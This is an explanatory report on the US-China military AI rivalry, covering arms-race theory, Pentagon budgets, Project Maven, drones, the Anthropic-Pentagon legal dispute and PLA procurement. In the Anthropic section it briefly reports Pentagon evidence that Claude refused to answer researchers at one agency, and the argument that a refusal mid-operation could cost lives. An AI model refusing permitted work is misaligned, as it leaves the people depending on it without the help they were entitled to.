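# The US-China Military AI Race and Its Effects on Other Countries

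## What are the United States and China competing over, and is it an arms race?

The United States and China are building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, and officials in each country cite the other as a reason to move quickly. Military AI here means software that learns from data, or that generates text, images or plans, and that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, weapons, cyber operations or planning. The rivalry took its present form around 2017. It also affects other countries that host American bases, make the chips, buy the drones or could be caught in a war between the two.

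One kind of military AI software is the decision-support system, which sorts information and proposes assessments, targets or plans to a human, who decides. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the US defence department started in April 2017 to pick out people and objects in drone video.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had a version for decades. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind its first policy on autonomous weapons, described one on the 80,000 Hours podcast. US warships have an air-defence mode that, once the crew switches it on, detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, because several may arrive at once and people react too slowly. Crews have seldom used such modes in combat.

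Cyber tools break into computers or defend them. Scharre's example is Stuxnet, malware that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel. It spread into networks with no internet connection and sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, though its makers could not steer it. Stuxnet was automated but did not use modern AI, which can also search for new weaknesses and perhaps adapt along the way. Information tools are mostly built on large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that answer questions and write reports. The same model can summarize a day's intercepted messages for an intelligence officer or write a thousand propaganda posts in a foreign language.

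### From 2017 to 2026

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who first led Maven, worried about what China's military would do with the same technology. In 2017, Beijing was planning for an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, calls its goal "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, urged technology companies to work with the military and warned of China's ambitions, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2022 Washington began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, partly to keep them from the PLA.

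The competition sped up in 2026. In April the Pentagon asked Congress for $102.5 billion for AI and drones in a single year. In June President Trump signed an executive order and then a national security memorandum, both calling for faster adoption of AI. On 13 September he declared that "whoever wins AI, wins". Later that month he and President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to open a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. But *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) concluded that neither government trusts the other's motives or wants to slow down.

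The United States and China are competing over computing power, AI models and hardware for robots. The most visible contest is over computing power, or compute, which AI needs for training and running and which comes mostly from specialised chips. The United States leads in compute, but the gap is narrower in AI models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators in May 2026 that the American lead in models was six to twelve months and that the latest government evaluation had found it a few months wider than before. He also accused China of copying American models for a fraction of what they cost to develop. China has the advantage in hardware for robots because it controls roughly 80% of several critical layers of the supply chain, including rare-earth magnets.

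Scharre thinks most of this matters less than it seems to. If the US military is five or perhaps ten years behind the commercial frontier in using AI, then a one-year lead in the laboratory "means nothing". In his view, the two armed forces are competing over adoption, to be the first to work out what the tools are good for. The concrete military question behind this contest is Taiwan, which Beijing claims and which, Scharre says, Xi has told the PLA to be ready to take by 2027. Scharre doubts that it will be ready. He worries about the moment when Chinese leaders believe their technology would let them get away with taking the island.

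### Why each side would hurry

People often confuse arms races with security dilemmas. An arms race is an unusually fast military build-up by rivals, each responding to the other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind, which can happen without a large increase in spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) takes the idea of the security dilemma from the political scientist Robert Jervis and adds a caution from Charles Glaser that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad, and may even deter it. The harm comes from how the rival responds. Germany, for example, adopted poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on it, and this led to more suffering on both sides without giving either a great advantage.

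In a simple game that illustrates the mechanism, each government chooses between restraint and acceleration. Restraint means testing AI systems fully and keeping people in charge of fast decisions. Acceleration means fielding the systems as soon as possible. Each outcome gets a score from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | China restrains | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
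| **US accelerates** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Mutual acceleration scores only 1 because neither side gains on the other, both pay for the effort, and both end up with less-tested machines. Rushed testing has killed people before. Under schedule pressure, the managers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. In April 2000, that hazard caused an Osprey crash that killed 19 service members.

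If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. If China accelerates, the United States scores 1 by accelerating and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by accelerating, whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries accelerate and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

If each side can inspect the other, a government that secretly breaks its restraint has a probability *p* of being discovered early enough for the rival to respond in kind, which brings both scores to 1. Cheating on a restrained rival then scores 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average. Mutual restraint still scores 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is above one third. Inspection also raises the honest side's average score against a cheating rival from 0 to *p*.

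This does not guarantee a good outcome. A government certain that its rival is racing still does better to race, since racing is then worth 1 and restraint only *p*. But the choice now depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is worth 3*q* + *p*(1 − *q*) and racing is worth (4 − 3*p*)*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better whenever *q* exceeds (1 − *p*)/(2*p*). If inspectors catch half of all violations, each government has to think its rival more likely than not to show restraint. If they catch 80%, any probability above one in eight is enough.

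The scores are invented, and there are at least three objections to them. First, inspection may be very hard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, which suggests a low *p*. Second, restraint may involve more than a single choice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages rivals to field immature systems sooner. The third and most serious objection is to the ranking itself. Glaser argues that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in reply. A government that trusts its own testing, or thinks automation makes its forces more precise, might prefer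 mutual acceleration to mutual restraint, in which case there is no dilemma for inspectors to solve.

### Does "arms race" fit?

Scharre argued in 2021 that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race. His first reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and most of the money and likely benefits lie outside the armed forces. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes the same point by noting that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, though the internet changed a great deal.

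His second reason is spending. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires abnormal growth in the military outlays of two or more nations at the same time. Their rivalry must drive the growth, not domestic causes, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, normal. In an arms race the rate is above 10% and can reach 25%. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a standard case. Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the 2020 budget included $5 billion for AI research and development, out of more than $700 billion. In the later interview he put the share at about 1% and said, "That's not even a priority."

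The table compares the figure with the budget requests for 2026 and 2027. The 2026 figures come from DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), except the total, which comes from the trade publication MeriTalk. The 2027 figures come from the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

| Fiscal year and what the figure covers | Amount | Share of the department's budget |
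|---|---|---|
| 2020, AI research and development (estimate) | $5bn | 0.7% |
| 2026, autonomous systems (request) | $13.4bn | 1.4% |
| 2027, AI lines alone (request) | $48.9bn | 3.4% |
| 2027, AI and drones together (request) | $102.5bn | 7.1% |

The rows do not measure quite the same thing. Of the $48.9 billion, $46 billion would go on data centres and other computing infrastructure. The drone money includes $14.4 billion for defence against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. The regular budget surely also includes some AI spending that the table does not capture. Even so, Scharre's "about 1%" was fair when he said it and roughly fair for 2026, though the 2027 request would make it out of date.

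The request is not law, however. Both 2027 rows are part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a special budget procedure. Lackey (2026) reported in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* in July that leading Republican appropriators had voiced doubts about the plan. Lackey discloses that he works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to American commands. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves only about $69 billion of the one-time money into regular funding, for purposes that include missile defence. If the package fails, Michael said in Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*, "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast."

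Wallace's own test concerns total military spending, and by that test the American numbers do look abnormal. The White House's Office of Management and Budget put the 2027 defence request at $1.5 trillion, 44% above 2026. This is only a request and is not adjusted for inflation, but no plausible correction would bring the increase near 5%. Rivalry with China explains some of the increase, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it. The request also pays for barracks repairs and for refilling munitions stocks, and the war that the United States launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 has drained the operating accounts.

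The case that a race is under way is stronger when military AI is considered by itself. The Pentagon's AI request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. Bloomberg Government's figure for 2020 was far higher, at $5 billion, which suggests that AI spending is counted loosely. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to test and field drones, received $225.9 million in 2026 and may get up to $54.6 billion in 2027, some 240 times as much. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counts 254 AI contracts held by the department in 2022 and 1,319 in 2026.

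There is also evidence that rivalry is behind the growth. In the May hearing, Michael called China "the main adversary" and told senators that the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons "absolutely" needed updating, citing lessons from Iran and what adversaries could now do, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

According to Hatz, scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole but accept that this competition could include an arms race in military applications. For the second point she cites, among others, a 2022 work that Scharre co-wrote. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre works, had already predicted many AI arms races rather than a single, exclusively military one.

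Wallace's definition of an arms race requires two countries to speed up together, and it is hard to tell whether China is speeding up because the PLA's AI budget is secret. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the budget exceeded $1.6 billion a year, but that estimate is old and only a minimum. At least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, which is evidence of demand but little evidence of how fast China is moving. So the term "arms race" does not fit AI as a whole. For drones and military AI, the 2027 US budget request shows American acceleration, if Congress funds it. A matching Chinese acceleration is plausible but has not been measured.

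### Who gains from the story

Abiri (2025), a law professor who teaches in China, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the idea of an AI "race" survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The paper traces the phrase through company filings and political speeches. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would settle the outcome of a global competition. Both companies were advising on government policy towards their own industry.

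His subject is civilian regulation, but others make a similar argument about military AI. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the Pentagon, pressed for a bigger military AI budget to counter China, and that each won several lucrative defence contracts. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In a report on the business of military AI, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the rush, quotes a claim by Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China.

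Sankar could be right about deterrence and also profit from saying so, but the profit is a reason to discount his claim when it comes without evidence. Some of what people in Washington believe about China seems to be of this kind. Scharre often hears there that an authoritarian government will automate its forces more readily because it distrusts its own people. But the serving and former Chinese officers he talks to sound sceptical of AI and keen to keep humans supervising it, though he worries that the PLA may take more risks with testing because it feels behind. Rendall and colleagues, who write about AI far beyond human ability rather than weapons as such, likewise judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it, while in the United States the belief in a race has already taken hold.

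Believing in an arms race can help cause one, even if the belief is false. In the game above, with inspectors who catch half of all violations, a government races as soon as it thinks its rival will probably not show restraint, whatever the rival actually intends. A sales pitch that moves *q* from 0.6 to 0.4 is enough to make a restrained government race, which then gives the other side good reason for alarm. Scharre, who objects to the label "arms race", worries about this too. He advises governments to stop talking of an "AI arms race" because the talk itself tempts others to skimp on testing.

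### Upheaval, and the countries outside

Forecasts about this rivalry often predict upheaval in the rest of the world. Here, "upheaval" means a measurable change in a country's security, livelihoods, public order or civil freedom that results from the US-China contest. Deaths, displacement, lost jobs or exports, riots, and arrests based on new surveillance can all count, but alarmed speeches do not. AI would probably have changed countries' labour markets even without the rivalry, so those changes alone do not qualify.

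What a country outside the rivalry stands to lose depends on its ties to the United States and China. Allies and other countries that host American forces, such as Japan and the Philippines, might become targets. This group may grow, since the Pentagon's $46 billion for computing would also pay for regional data centres outside the continental United States, next to its military commands. Other countries supply technology that both powers need. Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which builds machines that chipmakers depend on, are therefore exposed to export controls, the laws that restrict selling listed technology abroad.

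Countries that buy drones, cameras, chips or computing time from one or both rivals can be drawn into disputes between them. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that nearly matched those of its American competitors, a White House official accused the company of using Nvidia chips remotely through Thailand, which Beijing has denied. Neutral states such as Indonesia trade with both rivals and have no military alliance with either.

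The last group is the countries where the fighting happens. Others now study the wars in Ukraine and Iran for lessons about AI, though neither war was between the United States and China. Taiwan could be next, and it belongs to several of these groups because it sells the chips, buys American weapons, and is the most likely place for a war between the two rivals to begin.

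## What has each military built, and who is ahead?

There is more public evidence about the US military's AI than about the PLA's. American officials publish budget requests and promote their software at conferences, and in 2026 they had to defend one of their decisions in court. The PLA publishes far less, so outsiders learn about its AI mostly from its requests to suppliers, its parades and the work of American researchers. Comparisons are therefore between systems that Americans already use and systems that Chinese officers have said they want.

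### Hegseth's orders

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that ordered the whole Department of War to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He set up seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader who reports every month and had six months to deliver something to users.

Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry aims to improve simulations. For intelligence, Open Arsenal aims to turn what spies learn about enemy technology into weapons within hours. Project Grant is supposed to turn deterrence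 into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", a phrase Hegseth did not explain. The remaining two are for everyday work. GenAI.mil offers commercial AI models to three million soldiers and civilian staff, and Enterprise Agents automates office tasks.

The deadlines probably matter more than the projects. Hegseth wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made that a main criterion for choosing suppliers. An official who refuses a request for data from the department's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring rules. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how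 reliably a system does what people intend.

In the game of restraint and acceleration described earlier, restraint meant full testing. Hegseth committed to acceleration in writing. He also used the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre advises governments to avoid. He named no rival, but readers in Beijing would easily infer that he meant China.

### From a camera to a proposed target

The most heavily used software predates the memo. Google, Project Maven's first big partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The project's main product today is the Maven Smart System, which shows a live map of the battlefield. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a detailed public account in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

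Before Maven, drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports sat in separate systems with incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, says his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Maven puts the sources on one map, and in 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 of them.

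Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. After the user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, in which a human makes the decision after the software has suggested both the target and the weapon.

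Large language models add to this by letting an officer question the data in ordinary English, ask for possible courses of action or look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

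In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. This is a large saving in staff, even allowing for the difference between an exercise and a war. CSIS also concludes that Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence for that is thin. The published figures cover speed and staffing and don't include an error rate for the yellow boxes.

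Use of Maven has grown quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. The 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for directing fire.

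Scharre thinks the two militaries are competing over adoption, and by that standard Maven is the best evidence of American progress. It is part of the Pentagon's unfinished plan to link the sensors and commanders of every service in one network. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide this work and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

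### Drones requested and drones delivered

The American record on drones is weaker. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years. The exact number fielded is classified, but by the deadline the military seems to have had "only hundreds, not thousands", according to a Washington Times review that DroneXL (2026) cites.

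The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the job. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, described it to Breaking Defense (2026) as a "pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works to integrate it. The Pentagon requested a roughly 240-fold increase in the group's 2027 budget, which appears to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

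Most of that money will probably not arrive in the form requested, because it depended on reconciliation, as did the money for data centres. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said on 5 December 2026 that reconciliation was no longer the path. He still hopes to reach a $1.5 trillion defence budget through "different vehicles". MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate's bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the group. That increase would be some 13 times what the group had in 2026, so the American drone build-up is real, but it is much smaller than the headline figure, at about 5% of what the Pentagon wanted for the group.

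Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that the Army has supplied nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that troops launch from aircraft, vehicles or the ground, to 11 divisions and three task forces. It also reports that the company that came fourth in the long-range strike category of Drone Dominance, a Pentagon competition, won an award to build 5,000 drones. These totals don't show how many of the drones can choose their own targets, which would make them autonomous weapons.

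The US military may be shorter of trained drone operators than of drones. Trent Emeneker, who oversaw drone projects at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, says in Defense Daily's *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says* that the Army and the Marine Corps each train "dozens" of operators a year when they need thousands. He adds that neither budgets nor congressional approvals match the Pentagon's stated demand. The Pentagon plans to establish a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, but support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

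### The dispute with Anthropic

In his January memo, Hegseth also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order turned a dispute with one supplier into the year's main public fight over military AI.

The supplier was Anthropic, whose Claude models ran Maven's language features. It was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, and in July 2025 it was one of four to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It said that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It objected to mass surveillance on the grounds of rights. Hegseth's position was,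 in effect, that the law already limits what the armed forces may do and that suppliers should not add limits of their own.

Accounts differ on which side was asking for a change. According to CSIS, the Pentagon had accepted restrictions on both uses and now wanted them removed. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho, reports Anthropic's statement that it had requested two exceptions during the talks.

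On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. The same day Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company and that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the US government normally keeps for foreign adversaries. The war with Iran began the next day, and news reports describe the US military using Claude in it through Maven. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* reports that in March the Pentagon allowed exemptions for critical work with no alternative, though it wanted Claude out of nuclear and missile-defence systems first. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". By 1 May eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, had agreements covering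 classified systems.

Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against a critic, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for doing so. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling struck down one designation and the order that contractors stop all business with the company.

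On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law in this case, unlike the law in the first, does not require a supplier to have bad motives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The Pentagon only had to be reasonable in seeing a risk. It offered evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

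The majority's reasoning is weaker on the facts than on the law. Anthropic had fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with Claude after delivery, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it. Most software companies can also update their products, so by this reasoning the Pentagon could exclude almost any of them. Still, an officer who depends on a supplier's software has good reason to ask who can disable it.

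The ban on Claude in the Pentagon's own systems and contracts stands, but the wider boycott does not. A spokesperson said in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

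Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan and Avril Haines, have urged the court to do so. They argue that the ruling could deprive the government of advanced AI while it competes with China, and they cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. The Pentagon has other suppliers, so this loss looks modest. Their stronger argument, which MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also describes, is that companies have a reason to stop writing safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring a ban. People in other countries would then depend more on US law and Pentagon policy, and less on what suppliers refuse to sell, to limit American military AI.

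### What the PLA has asked for

Chinese leaders describe their military's modernization as a move from mechanization (tanks, ships and aircraft) through informatization (networks and data) to intelligentization (AI and other new technologies). The PLA is working on the last two at once. "Intelligentized warfare" rests on the belief that the side with better information wins. The PLA's main theory of victory is to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that connect its forces. AI is meant to find the weak points and help commanders act on them faster. The PLA also hopes that decision-support systems will make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers.

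Much of this comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal, which are notices inviting companies to bid. The PLA published them between January 2023 and December 2024, especially for companies that had not worked with it before. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find these notices in a larger set of procurement documents. They translated the notices with a language model, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

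The researchers define "AI-related" broadly, as anything that supports the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, including virtual-reality platforms and data collection. The number of AI systems that the PLA wanted must therefore be much smaller than the 9,000 notices. For this study the researchers mostly set aside notices about robots, chips, satellites and autonomous vehicles, and concentrated on sensing, command, cyber operations and targeting.

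Some of the requests were very specific, such as one for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Another was for software to automatically match intelligence from several sources to the location of a target. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Others were for software to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. There were also requests for facial and gait recognition, and for tools to make and detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio.

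A procurement request shows that some office wanted a product, not that a company delivered it or that a unit uses it. Most of the requests had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. This looks like experimentation, and many experiments fail. But public notices leave out classified programmes, which may include the most important work. Counting requests could therefore overstate China's progress for the first reason or understate it for the second, and nobody outside China can say which effect is larger. Readers cannot check the notices, because they are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to them as too sensitive.

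The study is better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has. Probasco and colleagues found the PLA seeking advanced American-designed semiconductors and using Chinese language models trained on American processors. This fits the earlier finding that university laboratories supporting the PLA had tried to obtain Nvidia chips. Neither finding shows how many chips the PLA has, but they suggest that its officers think Chinese substitutes are not yet good enough or not plentiful enough.

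Because the PLA is prototyping quickly, the researchers say, American leaders should reform procurement and set the conditions for rapid experimentation of their own. They also recommend talks with China on using decision-support systems responsibly. Their advice illustrates the security dilemma, since a Chinese analyst reading Hegseth's memo could easily make the same two recommendations to Beijing.

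### What the PLA has shown, and what Beijing says

At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA showed stealthy attack drones, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, very large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. That December, Chinese state media reported the first flight of the Jiutian, a large drone whose makers say it can release swarms of smaller ones. Parades and first flights show that these machines exist, but reveal little about how many the PLA has and almost nothing about whether their software can pick a target.

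On 18 November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Its material on AI is mostly about the commercial side. Two chapter titles show the commission's view that China is turning data "into assets and ammunition" and trying to control the AI industry from chips to finished models.

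Two days later the House committees on China and on homeland security published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigators looked at how American companies obtain these models, what data went into them and whether their makers had copied American ones without permission. The investigation was about American dependence on Chinese software, not what the PLA runs on its own networks. But an army can download an open-weight model as easily as a company can, and the CSET study indicates that the PLA does build on commercial language models.

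Nearly everything in the last few paragraphs comes from American institutions, and some of them, like the Commission, exist to look for danger in China's rise. They may have left out relevant information, but they are still useful sources, and Beijing has not published enough to replace them.

Beijing says it is catching up with a stronger power and wants rules for military AI. In a 2019 white paper, the Chinese government called its defence policy defensive, wrote that intelligent warfare was on the horizon and conceded that the PLA still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations talks on weapons, it urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. The claim that China is catching up fits the American evidence well. Its commitment to restraint is hard to check because Beijing publishes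 neither the PLA's AI budget nor its test results. The procurement notices do not settle the question either, because software that finds American submarines would help China both defend its coast and blockade Taiwan.

### Peace disease

In *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) try to correct what they see as an overwhelming focus on the PLA's strengths in American writing. The title is a phrase that Chinese officers use for the complacency of an army that has not fought for a long time. The study draws on written sources and interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly.

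They think the PLA could struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, striking and assessing targets that nobody planned for in advance. Maven speeds up this task. The procurement notices fit the study, because they show that the PLA is trying to buy AI to fix this known weakness.

Software may not be enough to fix the PLA's command problems. In the PLA, a military commander shares authority with a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party. Jones and colleagues expect this to slow decisions and cause confusion in combat. A decision-support system can produce a recommendation in seconds, but the two officers may still disagree about whether to follow it. The PLA has also purged many of its operational commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission, its highest command body, and may be replacing them with people chosen mainly for loyalty.

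Corruption could also harm AI by falsifying the records it learns from. Jones and colleagues give examples such as falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and padded proficiency reports. A model trained on invented maintenance logs would predict breakdowns badly. The study does not connect false records to AI, and there is no public evidence that they have harmed it.

The other weaknesses are more traditional. The PLA is poor at hunting submarines, has few overseas bases and struggles to make its services fight together. Nearly all of the study's judgements, though, are about what "could" or "would likely" happen in a war. Its interviewees come from armed forces that see China as a rival or threat, so they know the PLA well, but none of them has watched it fight a major war. Jones and colleagues also stress that China has improved "almost across the board" and that any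 military, including the American one, would face serious problems in a great-power war.

### The two side by side

The table sets out the best available figure for each side.

| | United States | China | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Lead of six to twelve months (Michael, May 2026) | Behind, but with cheap open-weight models | US |
| Compute | About 75% of tracked capacity (2025) | About 15% (2025) | US |
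| Drone manufacturing | One award for 5,000 drones (2026) | Roughly 80% of several critical layers of the supply chain | China |
| Data | 179 sources feeding one command's Maven (2024) | No public figure | Probably US |
| Combat experience | 13,000 targets struck in 38 days (2026) | No large war since 1979 | US |
| Organisation | Over 100,000 Maven users (September 2026) | Over 9,000 AI-related requests (2023–24), purged commanders | US, less clearly |

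The compute figures are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and they cover only the large AI clusters it tracked in 2025, which made up part of the world's total. They describe whole countries, and a military cannot simply use every chip in its territory. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, says his department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. This is why it wanted $46 billion for its own centres, and why the failure of reconciliation matters. The estimated American lead in compute is large, but the armed forces can use far less of that compute for secret work.

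China's clearest advantage is in drone manufacturing. By most estimates, the Shenzhen company DJI makes the majority of the world's commercial drones, and the motors, batteries and magnets come largely from Chinese factories. Consumer drones are not weapons, and the PLA has not shown that it can turn civilian output into trained units. But the United States is still learning to produce drones in quantity.

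Hegseth counts two decades of "combat-proven operational data" among the advantages that no other military can copy. China has nothing like it, but most of those data come from Iraq, Afghanistan and other places where American aircraft met little resistance. A model that has learned to spot trucks in a desert may be of little help in finding Chinese warships that are hiding and jamming its sensors. The same doubt applies to American combat experience, which was gained against much weaker opponents. China's last large war, against Vietnam in 1979, was too long ago to give its forces much useful experience.

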